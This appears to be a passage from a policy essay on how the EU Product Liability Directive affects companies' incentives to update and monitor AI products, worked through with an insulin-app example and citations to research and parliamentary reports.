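The case for making the updater pay is that it is usually best placed to prevent the harm. The woman sees only her own doses, while the company can compare thousands of users and correct every copy of the app at once. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, says that AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability to less powerful deployers, and that responsibility should rest with those best able to prevent harm.

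Under the Directive, a company can also be liable for leaving out a necessary safety update, which gives it a reason to release one. This incentive is weaker for updates that improve a product but aren't needed to keep it safe. Suppose the app leads to 10 serious injuries a year, all from limitations that don't count as defects, so the company owes nothing. An update would prevent six of them but cause one new injury through a defect. Total injuries would fall from 10 to five, but the company's liability would rise from nothing to €60,000. The company might still release the update to attract customers, but the liability rule would discourage it from doing so.

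If the 10 injuries came from a defect that the company had to fix, the company would have a much stronger incentive to release the update, because it would owe €600,000 without it and €300,000 with it. Liability is therefore most likely to discourage useful updates when the existing product causes harm but isn't legally defective.

A company could also give up its ability to update its product. It would then regain the defense that a defect arose after sale, but nobody could repair the product remotely. For an insulin app, that drawback seems to outweigh the benefit of the defense.

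Monitoring creates a similar problem, because a victim's lawyers may obtain the results. An internal report that 40 users received doubled doses would help the next claimant, so a manager might prefer not to commission it. But ignorance is a weak defense under the Directive, since courts ask what anyone could have discovered. The report could also help the company prevent injuries that would lead to claims. Article 7 also gives some protection, because releasing a better version isn't enough to prove that the old one was defective. However, courts do consider a recall when judging whether a product was defective, so a company may worry about how they will interpret a safety measure.

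Nobody can yet measure how the new rules affect monitoring or updates, but both sides make predictions. EU lawmakers expect the reform to encourage the use of AI, according to the Directive's preamble as reproduced by Denmark's parliament, Folketinget. Sweden and Germany support the defense for undiscoverable defects, arguing that it protects innovation and keeps insurance prices predictable. In Britain, the Law Commission's terms of reference, which Freshfields quotes, list "promoting innovation and adoption of emerging technologies" as a consideration in its review.

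Research on other products gives mixed results on whether liability encourages innovation. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that US laws limiting the liability of healthcare providers were associated with fewer patents for medical devices, which suggests that liability can encourage people to invent safer equipment. In later work, they found that a sudden rise in liability risk for companies supplying materials for medical implants greatly reduced innovation in implants. Patents are a poor measure of how carefully a company monitors an app or how often it repairs one. Raz and colleagues provide a closer comparison, describing manufacturers who stopped their medical software from learning so that they would not need repeated FDA approval. This shows that legal burdens can discourage learning, but the burden was seeking approval, not compensating patients.

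By December 9, 2030, the Commission must evaluate the Directive, including its costs and benefits and whether companies can get insurance. To learn whether liability discourages useful updates, it would also need to know how often companies updated and monitored their products before the new rules applied.
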